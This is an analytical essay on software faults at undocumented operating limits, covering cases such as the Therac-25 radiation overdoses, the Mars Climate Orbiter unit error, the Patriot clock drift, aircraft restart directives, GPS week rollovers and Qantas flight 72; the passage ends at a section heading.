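Operators also had little reason to treat an error message as a warning. Many messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, and the operator's manual did not explain them. Malfunction 54 meant that the dose had been either too high or too low. *Medical Devices*, a later account based on the same investigation, adds that AECL had expected only its own developers to see these messages. One therapist reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Most treatment pauses were harmless, and operators could clear them by pressing one key. The Tyler operator testified that her training had mentioned "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought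 an overdose was virtually impossible.

AECL's 1983 risk analysis gave the manufacturer no reason to look at the code. The analysis assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and it excluded any that remained. It did include the event "computer selects wrong energy", with a probability of one in a hundred billion, but it gave no justification for the figure and apparently counted only hardware failures. After the Hamilton accident, AECL suspected a faulty switch, although it could not reproduce the malfunction. It redesigned the switch arrangement and announced that the hazard rate had improved by a factor of at least 100,000. Yakima's physicist later gave this claim as a reason the staff had not suspected an overdose in December 1985.

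More conventional testing might not have helped much. Ed Miller of the FDA wrote in 1987 that tests were unlikely to find every error that depends on an operator acting at a precise moment, and pointed out that the machines had run for thousands of hours in factories and hospitals without an accident. But Leveson and Turner criticise nearly everything about how AECL made the software, including the scant documentation, the minimal testing of individual parts and the reliance on code as the only barrier to an overdose. They also consider the case unusual, because most computer-related accidents up to then had come from mistaken or incomplete requirements rather than coding errors. A sceptic could fairly say the Therac-25 shows only what happens when one person writes safety-critical code with hardly any supervision.

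### The alarm that stopped without a sign

That objection applies less to the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company. The software was part of the XA/21, a control-room system that GE Energy had sold to more than 100 utilities. On 14 August 2003, the alarm software stopped working about two hours before a blackout that cut power to some 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

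Power grid operators cannot watch every line and switch, so they rely on alarms to notice changes. According to the official inquiry, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* (2004), the last valid alarm at FirstEnergy arrived at 14:14. The alarm program then stalled while processing an event, and new data piled up until its buffers overflowed. At 14:41 the server running it failed. A backup server took over the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later. The backup on Ariane 5, by contrast, had itself run into the same fault as the active unit.

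The company's computer staff received automatic pages about the servers. They had restarted the main server by 15:08, and its diagnostics showed every expected process running, although the alarm program was still frozen. They did not tell the control room about the failures or ask whether alarms were arriving.

Between 15:05 and 15:42 three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and shut off, but the operators received no alarms. When a neighbouring utility rang about an earlier brief interruption on one of these lines, the FirstEnergy operator dismissed the report because his own screens showed nothing. A dispatcher realised only at 15:42 that the alarms were not working. At about 16:06 the loss of another overloaded line set off the cascade.

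Finding the cause took about eight weeks. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) reports the explanation given by Mike Unum, a manager at GE Energy. Because of a coding error, two processes could write to the same data structure at the same time. If the writes came within milliseconds of each other, they corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an infinite loop. GE's team searched about a million lines of code, and could reproduce the failure only by adding deliberate delays while feeding alarms into the program, which gave the writes more time to collide.

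In a statement, GE Energy (2004) objected to reports that its software had caused the blackout and said that operators still had access to accurate information. The Task Force's findings partly support the company. The rest of the control system went on collecting valid data, and the Task Force also blames uncut trees, poor training and poor communication, so the bug did not cause the blackout by itself. But the operators would have had to search many separate displays by hand to find the changes, and they had no reason to start while they believed the alarms were working. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the technical analysis by the industry's reliability council, concludes that losing the alarms would have been only a partial handicap if the operators had known about it.

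Unum told The Register that the XA/21 had run for more than three million hours, or about 340 years, without triggering the bug, and he doubted that more testing would have found it. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist who had long collected reports of such failures, blamed the industry for ignoring known methods of building robust systems. They could both be right, because waiting for two writes to collide is a poor way to find a race condition, but allowing only one task to write at a time would have prevented this one even if nobody had noticed it.

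### What the operators could have known

Investigators found no document that warned users about these limits in advance. No manual contained an instruction to wait eight seconds before correcting a letter, or to avoid pressing a button on the 256th pass. AECL first gave instructions on the subject after the second Tyler accident, when it asked hospitals to remove the cap of the cursor-up key and tape the switch open. FirstEnergy's staff knew their alarms could fail because they had failed before, but this kind of lock-up was new to them.

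Operators also could not have seen that they were approaching any of these limits. The Tyler operator could have noticed how fast she was typing, but she had no reason to think it mattered. The variable Class3 never appeared on a screen, and nobody in a control room can watch for two writes a few milliseconds apart.

Operators had only poor signals that something was wrong. At Tyler the console reported a malfunction and a dose far below the prescription, because the intense beam had saturated the chambers that measured it. At Yakima the console showed no dose. FirstEnergy's alarm program gave no indication that it had stopped, and the company had no separate device to check it. Its operators had only indirect clues. Charts in the control room had gone flat, phone calls did not match the screens, and no alarms were printing, although NERC notes that scores of routine ones would normally have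 printed in that time.

All of these failures fell inside the apparent operating domain. One operator corrected a typing error, another returned a turntable to its place, and an alarm program received alarms. The power grid was also still within its limits when the alarms stopped, nearly an hour before the first of the three lines went out of service. A defender of the boundary claim could call each failure systematic, because the same keystrokes with the same timing would produce it again. Hager did learn to produce one at will, but only after two patients had received fatal doses. Until then, the same correction, made a little more slowly, had looked safe.

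## Numbers in the wrong unit: Mars Climate Orbiter

A fault in a program on the ground destroyed NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999. The program's results were too small by the same factor every time, and navigators relied on them for about five months. The fault did not depend on timing, unlike those in the Therac-25 and in FirstEnergy's alarm program, which did harm only when events coincided within seconds or milliseconds.

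The program calculated a quantity in pound-force seconds, and the software that received the result treated it as newton-seconds. Both programs ran without a detectable error, unlike the computer on Ariane 5. Computers usually store a measurement as a number without its unit. A type check, which tests whether a value is the right kind of data, would have passed because the value was a number, as expected. A range check, which tests whether a value lies between set limits, catches a wrong unit only if the resulting value falls outside them. These values were a little under a quarter of the correct ones, which made each thruster firing look weaker than it was.

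### From a thruster firing to a trajectory

The orbiter was supposed to study the Martian weather and relay signals from a second spacecraft, the Mars Polar Lander. The contractor Lockheed Martin Astronautics built the orbiter and operated it from Denver. Navigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California calculated its position and course. The fullest account of the loss is NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999).

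The orbiter controlled its orientation with reaction wheels, which are flywheels inside the spacecraft. Sunlight pressing on the solar array twisted the orbiter slightly, and the wheels absorbed the twist by changing speed. They could do this only up to a point, so from time to time the thrusters fired to let them return to a normal speed. NASA calls this procedure angular momentum desaturation, or AMD. Each firing also pushed the whole spacecraft slightly off its previous path, and the navigators had to allow for that. They learned about it in four steps:

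1. The spacecraft radioed data about the firing to Earth.
2. A ground program called SM_FORCES (for "small forces") processed the data, using the firing times and the manufacturer's figures for thruster performance.
3. The program wrote its results to the AMD file, including the impulse, which is force multiplied by time.
4. JPL's navigation software used data from the file to model the trajectory.

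The Software Interface Specification defined the format and units of the AMD file. It required newton-seconds, but SM_FORCES wrote pound-force seconds. One pound-force is 4.45 newtons.

Suppose that one firing delivered an impulse of exactly 1 pound-force second. The orbiter had a mass of 629 kg at launch, and dividing the impulse by the mass gives the change in velocity:

| | What happened | What the navigation software assumed |
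|---|---|---|
| Number in the file | 1 | 1 |
| Unit | pound-force second | newton-second |
| Impulse in newton-seconds | 4.45 | 1 |
| Change in velocity | 7.1 mm/s | 1.6 mm/s |

The software would have missed a velocity change of 5.5 mm/s. That is very slow, but a spacecraft keeps whatever velocity it gains. In a straight line, the orbiter would be about 470 metres from its calculated position after a day and 47 km from it after 100 days. The real path curved around the Sun, so these distances are only rough estimates.

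Later accounts sometimes get the direction of the error wrong. NASA's *Lost In Translation* (2009), a training case study, describes the ground software as increasing the figures by a factor of 4.45, but the investigation board found they were too low by that factor.

The spacecraft's own computer did the same calculation correctly in metric units. It routinely sent the results to Earth, but the navigators didn't know this until long after launch. The board thought that comparing those results with the tracking data early on might have exposed the mistake.

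### How the errors added up

The thrusters fired for this purpose 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected. The navigators had assumed the orbiter was much like Mars Global Surveyor, an earlier spacecraft with solar arrays on both sides. The new orbiter had a single array on one side, so sunlight twisted it more. The original plan was to turn the spacecraft 180 degrees every day so that the twists would cancel out. Engineers later dropped this "barbecue" mode as unnecessary, but nobody told the navigators how that would affect the trajectory.

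Each firing therefore widened the gap between the calculated path and the real one, much as a small clock error built up in the Patriot missile-defence system. The final gap was about 170 km. If the gap grew in proportion to the number of firings, it would have been only 12 to 17 km had the thrusters fired as often as the navigators expected, and the orbiter would probably have survived. The wrong unit might then have stayed in the software undetected.

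Tracking would normally reveal an error of this kind. The navigators measured the Doppler shift in the frequency of the orbiter's radio signal, which shows how fast a spacecraft is moving towards or away from Earth. It does not show sideways motion, and most of the thrust from these firings was sideways as seen from Earth. The thrust was also mostly at right angles to the orbiter's direction of travel, and it brought the real path closer to Mars than the calculated one. In a second report, which NASA (2000) published the following March, the board called it a considerable risk to rely on tracking a single spacecraft from Earth, because unobserved disturbances could accumulate over such a long journey.

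The estimates of the orbiter's closest approach to Mars fell steadily in its last two weeks:

| When | Altitude at closest approach |
|---|---|
| 8 September, target of the fourth course correction | 226 km |
| In the week after that correction, made on 15 September | 150–170 km |
| About an hour before the engine burn on 23 September | as low as 110 km |
| Reconstructed after the loss, with the right units | 57 km |

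Engineers thought the orbiter could not survive below an altitude of 80 km. The main engine started on schedule, and about four minutes later the signal disappeared, 49 seconds before the orbiter should have passed behind Mars. The orbiter either broke up in the atmosphere or flew through it and back into orbit around the Sun.

### Warnings during the flight

For the first four months the navigators could not use the AMD files, because the files had format errors and incorrect data about the spacecraft's orientation. Lockheed Martin emailed them when a firing took place, and the navigators modelled its effect themselves. They began using the corrected files in April 1999. Within a week it was clear that the files understated the effect of the firings.

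Leveson, in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, sees this history as a warning. The program had needed four months of repairs, which made it a good candidate for manual checks or an alternative calculation, but the project kept relying on it without either.

More signs followed in the spring and summer. The navigators calculated the orbit separately from Doppler data, from range data (the measured distance to the spacecraft), and from both together. The Doppler-only solutions consistently put the orbiter closer to Mars than the others did, and nobody resolved the disagreement. The navigators also noticed differences between the Doppler signal they predicted and the one they received around the times of the firings. They discussed these by email instead of filing a formal JPL "Incident, Surprise, Anomaly" report, which would have required someone to follow the problem until it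 was resolved.

The last opportunity to raise the orbiter to a safer altitude was an optional fifth course correction. The team discussed it shortly before arrival but did not carry it out. Nobody had completed the analysis, tests and procedures for it, and the commands already running on board left no time to send a new manoeuvre and check the result. A changed orbit might also have left the orbiter unready to relay signals when the Polar Lander arrived in December. *Lost In Translation* faults the team for deciding by the timetable instead of weighing the risk. The latest altitude estimate was still 30 km above the survival limit, but it had fallen by more than 100 km in about two weeks, which was a good reason to doubt it.

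Four days after the loss, the navigators met the spacecraft engineers to discuss how they had modelled the velocity changes. The wrong unit was discovered two days later. If they had held this discussion in April, it might well have saved the mission.

### The root cause and the missing checks

NASA's draft rules for investigations defined a root cause as the first action or omission in the chain that policy, practice or procedure could have controlled. By that definition the board found only one, the failure to use metric units in the ground software. It also listed eight contributing causes:

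- Nobody detected during the flight that the model of the velocity changes was wrong.
- The navigators, who had joined shortly before launch, did not know the spacecraft well.
- The team did not perform the fifth course correction.
- Systems engineers did not manage the change from development to operations adequately.
- The different parts of the project communicated poorly.
- The navigation team was too small and was handling three missions at once.
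- Staff lacked training, including in why they had to follow the interface specification.
- The project did not test the ground software adequately against its requirements.

NASA's managers emphasized the failure to catch the error. In JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss* (1999), a press release issued a week after the loss, Edward Weiler, NASA's head of space science, said that people sometimes make errors and that "the problem here was not the error". He blamed NASA's systems engineering and the checks that should have detected it. Carl Pilcher, the agency's science director for solar system exploration, made the same argument in the Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error* and declined to blame Lockheed Martin. An independent panel agreed in NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Report* (2000). The panel considered errors inevitable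 in complex space systems and said that projects must be able to catch them, but that this one had let a single error end the mission.

Weiler's statement is too strong as an account of what caused the loss, since either correct units or a working check would have saved the orbiter. It is more convincing as advice about what to change, because a manager can require a test but can't order programmers to stop making mistakes. The board found no sign that anyone had tested SM_FORCES from end to end, from the thruster data to the finished trajectory. It attributed this partly to the project's failure to identify the ground software as critical to the mission, which meant the software got less review than it should have. The programming team was also inexperienced and had no specialists to guide it.

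A lack of money contributed to these gaps. The independent panel estimated that the joint orbiter and lander project was underfunded by at least 30%. Because the budget, launch date and scientific goals were all fixed, managers could respond to difficulties only by accepting more risk.

The failure involved human judgement as well as missing checks. Oberg (2000), in *Houston, we have a problem*, reports that managers did not take the navigators' worries seriously, assumed that all was well unless someone could prove otherwise, and afterwards blamed the navigators for poor documentation. According to The Space Review's *The dark side of space disaster theories*, managers would not respond without proof that the probe was off course. The investigation board described the breakdown more gently, saying that the navigators did not communicate their concerns effectively and the spacecraft team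 did not understand them. On either account, the navigators had evidence of a problem, and the project carried on as if the calculated path were right. The Ariane 5 investigators had criticised a similar assumption three years earlier.

### Two more plausible signals

Leveson studied the orbiter alongside four other spacecraft accidents. In all five, the software either kept running while doing something wrong or did exactly what its designers had specified, but at the wrong moment. Two of the others also involved values that looked valid.

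In April 1999 a Titan rocket left a military communications satellite, Milstar, in a useless orbit. An engineer had entered a wrong constant in a filter for the rocket's roll rate, the speed at which it turns about its long axis. The constant reduced every roll measurement to zero. The Earth's rotation should have produced a small reading on the launch pad, but zero was a valid value and seemed plausible for a rocket standing still. Nobody had the job of checking that reading on launch day. Engineers at the launch site had noticed problems and reported them to Denver, where apparently nobody took them seriously.

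The Mars Polar Lander disappeared during its descent in December 1999. It sent no data on the way down, so investigators could identify only a probable cause. Sensors in the legs signalled touchdown, but they also tended to produce a brief false signal when the legs unfolded high above the ground. Engineers knew about the false signal, but the software requirements did not describe it. The software probably treated it as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres up, so that the lander hit the surface at 22 metres per second. As with the orbiter's impulse figures, the data arrived intact but the receiving program misinterpreted it.

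### A specification that the code broke

The interface specification for Mars Climate Orbiter stated the limit by requiring newton-seconds, but the code did not comply. In the Ariane 5 case, by contrast, the guidance unit followed its specification. The Mars Climate Orbiter limit was also unusual because no operating condition took the system across it. SM_FORCES wrote the wrong unit after every thruster firing, regardless of the firing's size or the spacecraft's location.

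The operators had a better chance of anticipating trouble than the people in any of the earlier cases, because they had months of residuals, methods that disagreed and successively lower altitude estimates. But they could not tell what the true altitude was or how much of the uncertainty came from one file.

Neither program signalled a failure. The only signs of one came from comparing the calculated path with the tracking data, and somebody had to interpret them. The spacecraft worked as commanded until it reached Mars, which made the navigation seem more trustworthy than it was. JPL had successfully navigated spacecraft between planets for 30 years, and the board found a widespread belief that "Orbiting Mars is routine."

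The orbiter is a weaker counterexample to the absolute claim than the Therac-25, because a document stated the rule and the navigators had evidence that something was wrong. But it does more to undermine the idea that following the manual keeps a conventional system safe, because the error entered the navigators' calculations when they read the file in the unit that the specification prescribed.

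## Counters and clocks that run out: Patriot, Boeing 787, Airbus A350 and GPS

The wrong unit in the Mars Climate Orbiter software affected the first thruster firing and every later one. Other faults take effect only after a system has run for a certain time. They usually involve a counter, a stored number that a program raises by one at regular intervals to keep track of time. Once a counter reaches the largest value its storage can hold, the next step either returns it to the beginning, as happened with Class3 in the Therac-25, or causes an error. The time before this happens is the number of available values multiplied by the interval between steps.

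Elapsed time is therefore an input to the program, although nobody enters it. Testers usually restart a system before each test, which resets the counter to zero. A thousand ten-hour tests add up to 417 days of running, but none of them shows what happens in the eleventh hour. Years of reliable service also don't show how the system behaves over longer runs if operators switch it off every night.

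### Patriot at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A battery of Patriot air-defence missiles was protecting the air base there, but it did not engage the Scud. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the program code and the Army's analysis and published its findings in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

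The Patriot's clock became slightly less accurate with every tick, rather than overflowing. The computer counted time since start-up as a whole number of tenths of a second, and had to convert the count to seconds before it could predict a missile's path. This amounts to multiplying by 0.1, which has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. In binary, 0.1 is 0.000110011001100…, which repeats forever, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. GAO's figures fit a value cut off after 23 binary places, which is 0.0999999046. Each tick therefore lost about 0.0000000954 seconds. In 100 hours the clock ticked 3,600,000 times, so the error grew to about 0.343 seconds.

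A third of a second matters when the target is a ballistic missile. After the radar first detected a possible Scud, the computer calculated a "range gate", the small region of sky in which the missile should appear next, and ignored everything outside it. An error in the time moved this window away from the missile:

| Hours since start-up | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the window (metres) |
|---|---|---|
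| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances imply a speed of about 2,000 metres per second. GAO elsewhere gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, at which the last shift would be nearer 575 metres. Either distance was far too large for tracking. Army officials said the system could not track a Scud once the window had shifted by 50 percent, which happened after about 20 hours. If 137 metres was half the window, after 100 hours the window was off by two and a half times its own length. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

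The Patriot's designers built it to shoot down aircraft over Europe, and expected it to move often and run for only a few hours in one location. In the Gulf, the Army put batteries in permanent positions to defend against Scuds. It also modified the software six times during the conflict, and each installation meant shutting a battery down for at least an hour or two. Those shutdowns must have reset the clock, which probably made the fault harder to notice.

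US commanders chose not to attach data recorders to their batteries because they feared the recorders would shut the system down unexpectedly. Israeli commanders used them, and on 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received Israeli data showing that the window had shifted by 20 percent after 8 hours. The shift grows in proportion to time, so it would reach 50 percent after 20 hours, but nobody in the Army used the data to calculate this. Officials thought the Israeli experience was atypical and assumed that other users did not run their batteries for 8 hours at a time.

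Army officials corrected the Patriot software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they also warned users that "very long run times" could shift the radar's tracking window, but did not say how long was too long. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Until then, the crew could have removed the timing error by switching the computer off and on again, which took 60 to 90 seconds.

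The limit was only partly documented. The original plan assumed short periods of operation, and the late warning contained no number. The crew needed to watch only how long their battery had been running, which they could easily have known, but they had no figure to compare it with. GAO describes no alarm or error message. The boundary claim can reasonably be defended here, because the Army was using the Patriot against faster targets and for longer than its designers had intended. But the Army had chosen that use, and two weeks before the attack its experts had enough information to calculate the limit.

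### Restart orders for the 787 and the A350

The Patriot's software dated from an era of small computers, but regulators have since found similar limits in two of the newest airliners. In April 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an airworthiness directive, a binding order to correct an unsafe condition, for every Boeing 787 (Federal Register, 2015). Each of the aircraft's generator control units contains a counter that overflows after 248 days of continuous power, which puts the unit into a failsafe mode. If an airline had started the four main units at the same time, all four would enter that mode together, and the aircraft would lose all its alternating-current power, whatever the phase of flight.

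The FAA did not give the size of the counter, but it was almost certainly a signed 32-bit integer counting hundredths of a second. Such an integer has 2^31 non-negative values, so the counter would run out after 248.55 days. Boeing found the fault in laboratory testing, and the FAA mentioned no case in service. The FAA ordered airlines to switch off the electrical power at least every 120 days, and estimated that this would take one hour's work and cost $85 each time.

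*Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes*, which the FAA (2016) issued at the end of November that year, addresses another time limit in the 787. Each of the plane's three flight control modules would reset after 22 days of continuous power. If all three reset at once, the control surfaces on the wings and tail could briefly stop responding to the pilots. The directive required airlines to restart the modules every 21 days.

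The third limit is harder to detect from the cockpit. The 787 sends airspeed, altitude, attitude and engine readings over a shared data network, and a monitoring function checks the age of each message so that old readings are not mistaken for current ones. In a directive of the same title (2020), the FAA warned that this function might stop after 51 days of continuous power. If a network switch also failed, both pilots could see misleading values on their displays without warning. The FAA did not explain the 51-day figure. A 32-bit count of milliseconds runs out after 49.7 days, which is close to 51 but does not match, so the cause was not necessarily another simple counter.

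The earlier orders did not protect airlines against this fault. The 120-day interval was too long, and the 21-day order let airlines restart only the flight control modules. In its *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2020), the FAA told foreign regulators that no rule then required a restart of the whole aircraft within 51 days. There were 961 aircraft of the type worldwide.

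The Airbus A350 had a much shorter limit. According to *Airworthiness Directive 2017-0129* (2017) from the European regulator, EASA, airlines had reported that some avionics systems lost contact with the aircraft's data network. Analysis showed that this could happen after 149 hours of continuous power, a little over six days. The effects ranged from losing a backup to completely losing a particular function. EASA ordered airlines to restart the aircraft on the ground at least every 149 hours.

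EASA referred to an "internal timer" without describing it. A timer that runs out after 2^29 milliseconds, or 149.13 hours, is a plausible explanation, but this is inferred from the number alone. If so, the longest interval EASA allowed left a margin of about eight minutes.

| System | Limit on continuous power | How the fault came to light | Longest interval between restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 787 generator control units | 248 days | Laboratory testing | 120 days |
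| 787 flight control modules | 22 days | Reports to the FAA, origin not stated | 21 days |
| 787 data monitoring | 51 days | Boeing's report to the FAA, origin not stated | Set by a Boeing bulletin |
| A350 avionics network | 149 hours | Failures in service | 149 hours |

Before these faults came to light, airlines seem to have had no document that stated the limits. The earliest warnings that the regulators cite are messages that Boeing and Airbus sent between four days and two months before the directives. Maintenance crews could have noted how long an aircraft had been powered on, but had no reason to. An article reposted by the International Federation of Airworthiness says it is usual for airliners to stay powered on for weeks or longer.

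Pilots would certainly notice a loss of all alternating current, but only after it had happened. A350 operators noticed and reported the lost functions. The 51-day fault, however, could have given pilots no sign that anything was wrong.

The A350 failure is stronger evidence against the absolute claim than the 787 fault, because the A350's systems failed in ordinary service at a limit that nobody had told the airlines about. The 787's generator fault was just as hidden, but Boeing found it on the ground, and few aircraft are likely to stay powered on continuously for 248 days.

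### Certification, restarts and identical copies

Both aircraft types had passed certification, which is much stricter than the checks on most commercial software. Certification relies heavily on written requirements and evidence that the code meets them. If no requirement specifies how long a unit must run without a restart, a test programme can cover every requirement without running any unit for 248 days. A reviewer who noticed the generator counter might have reasoned that no aircraft stays powered on for eight months. The Ariane engineers had similarly left a variable unprotected because they believed it had a large margin.

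An engineer who knows about a counter can start it just below its maximum value and see the overflow within a minute, rather than waiting eight months. An endurance test takes longer but can also expose a counter that nobody has thought about. The Army ran one on the Patriot after the war. A week-long test might have exposed the A350 fault, depending on how closely the test equipment matched the aircraft.

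A restart sets the counter back to zero but leaves the fault in the code. These failures are systematic. They happen at a fixed time after start-up, so restarting the unit at shorter intervals prevents them. Someone has to keep remembering to do this until corrected software is available, which took years for the 787's generators. Another directive of the same title (2018) required new software in all six generator control units on each aircraft (the four main ones and two others) and gave airlines until November 2019 to install it. For the A350, EASA revised its order in *Airworthiness Directive 2017-0129R1*, effective in July 2019, so that airlines could install new software and stop the restarts.

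The directives also changed the answer to the first of the three questions. Once the FAA had published the 248-day limit, it was as clear as any in a manual, and an airline that followed the order was safe from that fault. This supports a modest version of the boundary claim, in which people can set exact limits that avoid a fault in specified software after they have found it. Aircraft had no such protection during the years they flew before the fault was discovered.

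Switching on an aircraft's power normally starts every unit within moments, so identical units count up in step and fail together. This is a common-cause failure like the one on Ariane 5, except that the shared input is time since start-up. If an airline started the four generator control units on different days, they would reach the limit on different days, and the first failure would be a warning. The ordered restart puts all the counters back in step, which is harmless as long as the next restart is not missed.

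### The week number in GPS

The Global Positioning System (GPS) has a counter of this type that restarting cannot reset. Telephone networks, power grids and banks get the time from the signals of GPS satellites, which carry atomic clocks. The main civil signal includes the date as a 10-bit week number, which runs from 0 to 1,023 and then starts again. The count began on 6 January 1980, returned to 0 in August 1999 and on 6 April 2019, and will do so again in November 2038.

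The satellites work normally on these dates, but they broadcast a correct but ambiguous week number. Week 378, for instance, occurred in April 1987, November 2006 and July 2026. The receiver has to determine which of these is meant, and the U.S. Navy says the user's equipment or software is responsible for counting past cycles.

One common solution is to give the receiver a base date, often the day its manufacturer created the firmware (the device's built-in software). The receiver assumes that the present is within 1,024 weeks of that date. A receiver with a base date in 2010 would handle the April 2019 rollover correctly. But it would have its own rollover 1,024 weeks after its base date, in 2029 or 2030, when its calendar would jump back almost 20 years. The Department of Homeland Security's *Upcoming Global Positioning System Week Number Rollover Event*, a memo from April 2018, warned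 owners about both kinds of rollover and reported that some devices had already failed in tests of the 2019 date.

Most users had no trouble with the GPS rollover in April 2019. StateScoop's *NYC works to reboot wireless network after GPS update crashed it* reports that it brought down New York City's private wireless network and caused a few flight cancellations. Spirent, a company that sells GPS testing equipment, reports that Australia's weather bureau took 56 weather balloons out of service on 8 April to update their receivers. The bureau said its supplier had warned it only the day before, after the rollover.

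The best-documented failure was in New York. Gartner's *NYCWiN Incident Assessment* (2019), a review for the city, explains that the network's radio sites needed GPS time to stay synchronised with one another. When the week number returned to zero, the control centre began receiving alerts that sites had lost their lock on the satellites. The sites ran for a while on stored time data, then went down one by one during the night as the data expired. The network was not fully restored until 17 April. About ten city agencies lost service, including some responsible for public safety.

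Corrected firmware was already on sale, but technicians would have had to visit every site to install it, and the contractor, Northrop Grumman, had not raised this option with the city. Gartner also blamed the network's age. The city had been planning for years to close it, and ageing equipment due for replacement tends to get less attention.

This case is the strongest support so far for the boundary claim. The limit was in the published GPS specification, and anyone could have calculated the date, to the second, decades ahead. The operators also received alerts as the failure began. But they apparently did not know that their own receivers still had the old firmware, so having a clear limit did not protect them.

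### Receivers with their own dates

Rollovers are much harder to anticipate when the date depends on a choice made in a device's firmware. The US government's page *GPS Week Number Rollover* mentions equipment that became faulty several months before or after April 2019. In some Cisco products, a supplier's adjustment had moved the date to 3 November 2019.

More such dates fell in 2025 and 2026. Teltonika's *No GPS signal from 01.01.2025* reports that some of the company's older vehicle trackers stopped detecting satellites on New Year's Day. MOBATIME's *GPS Week Number Rollover 2025* lists clocks that would roll over in September and December of that year, and others due between 2028 and 2031. OXTS, which makes navigation units, had added a correction to older products to get them past the 2019 rollover, and later warned customers that the correction would expire in August 2026.

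Restarting does not fully fix these faults. The UK's Maritime & Coastguard Agency advised in *Safety Bulletin 25 Furuno navigation & communication equipment (incl GMDSS)* that a cold start should recover the position on ships with affected receivers but could not restore the date. Restoring the date required new firmware or a new receiver, where either existed.

In July 2026 a restart set off a national telephone failure in Australia. The phone company Telstra runs a small number of time servers, which supply the time to the rest of its mobile network. Hochstein (2026), in *Thoughts on the July 8th Telestra outage report*, places them in Sydney, Melbourne and Perth. One server passes the time to others, which pass it on again. UTS's *A timing glitch was behind Telstra's nationwide outage* (2026) explains that this arrangement is cheap but allows a single server at the top to send the wrong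 time to every machine below it.

The Melbourne server originally took its time from another server. After it lost that connection in October 2025, staff switched it to its internal GPS card, according to TelSoc's *CommsDay Story of the Week*. Nobody properly recorded the change or added the card to the maintenance procedures. The card also lacked a firmware update for a known rollover. Telecompaper's *Telstra had manufacturer warning before nationwide outage* reports that the manufacturer had told Telstra about the update months before the failure.

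On 8 July engineers finished planned work on the Melbourne server and switched it back on at 2:50 am. Tech Audit Partners' external investigation, *TAP Findings for Telstra Outage*, found that the GPS card had reset during the work and begun to send out a date in 2006. 22 November 2006 was exactly 1,024 weeks before 8 July 2026. The card had presumably kept the right date until the reset because a running receiver can count forward from the last week, whereas one that has reset must work out the date again. The wrong date then spread through the core of the mobile network. Telstra restored the main service at about 4 pm, but some calls still went wrong until the following afternoon, according to a University of Queensland status page.

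The investigators attributed the failure to an update that nobody had installed. An early newspaper report, which UTS cites, had blamed a faulty update. The supplier's bulletins had documented the rollover, but Telstra's records did not show that its network depended on the card. The engineers in Melbourne could see no sign that switching the server back on was dangerous, because the same card had been supplying the time for nine months. When the card failed, it sent a wrong date in the normal format, and other machines in the network accepted it.

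## Rare inputs the program mishandled: Qantas flight 72 and the 2023 UK air traffic failure

Anyone who knows the size of a counter can calculate when it will run out. The timing of other faults can't be calculated this way, because they take effect only when several inputs occur in a particular combination. The program can handle each input on its own, but the combination triggers logic that has never run.

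Testers can't try every combination of message features because there are too many. If each of 20 features may be present or absent, there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 combinations, even before counting the order and timing of messages. A busy system may still receive the rare ones. Suppose a fault occurs only when six independent conditions hold, and each holds for one message in 15. All six will coincide about once in 15^6, or 11.4 million, messages. A system that handles 8,000 messages a day would receive that many in about four years.

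### How the A330 filtered its angle of attack

On 7 October 2008 Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 carrying 315 people from Singapore to Perth, was cruising at 37,000 feet in clear weather when its nose suddenly dropped. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated for three years, and its report, *In-flight upset* (2011), explains how a filter meant to block bad data let some through.

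The filter processed readings of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. The A330's flight control computers therefore push the nose down when they calculate that the angle is too large, whatever the pilots do with the controls.

Three separate units measured the angle, each with its own sensor. The usual way to combine three readings is to take the middle one, so that a single wild value has no effect, and the A330 did this for most quantities. But sensor 1 was on the left of the fuselage, and sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. If the aircraft flew slightly sideways, 2 and 3 could both be wrong in the same way and outvote a correct reading from 1. Airbus therefore used the average of readings 1 and 2, and added three protections:

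- If a reading differed from the middle one by more than a set amount for over 1 second, the computers ignored that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
- As soon as reading 1 or 2 differed by that much, the computers stopped using both and kept the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
- In normal operation, a limit on the rate of change smoothed out sudden jumps.

Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest time an aircraft could rely on an old value while manoeuvring, so the computers had to use new readings after that. For that one sample, they averaged readings 1 and 2 without limiting the change or comparing them with the middle reading.

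This worked for almost every error. If an error lasted more than a second, the computers rejected the unit, and a shorter one was over before they took the fresh reading. The method failed when there were two short spikes and the second was in progress exactly 1.2 seconds after the first began. The table follows the ATSB's reconstruction, except that the size and length of the first spike are illustrative.

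| Time since the first spike began | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Value the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3° (stored) |
| 0.5 s | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° (stored) |
| 1.2 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° |

The computers responded to the 26° value by moving the elevators (the control surfaces on the tail) 10° nose-down. Stall protection supplied 4° of this, and a correction for the aircraft's behaviour at high speed supplied the other 6°. A value above 30° would have switched off the stall protection, and the dive would have been gentler.

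### Two dives and a confused cockpit

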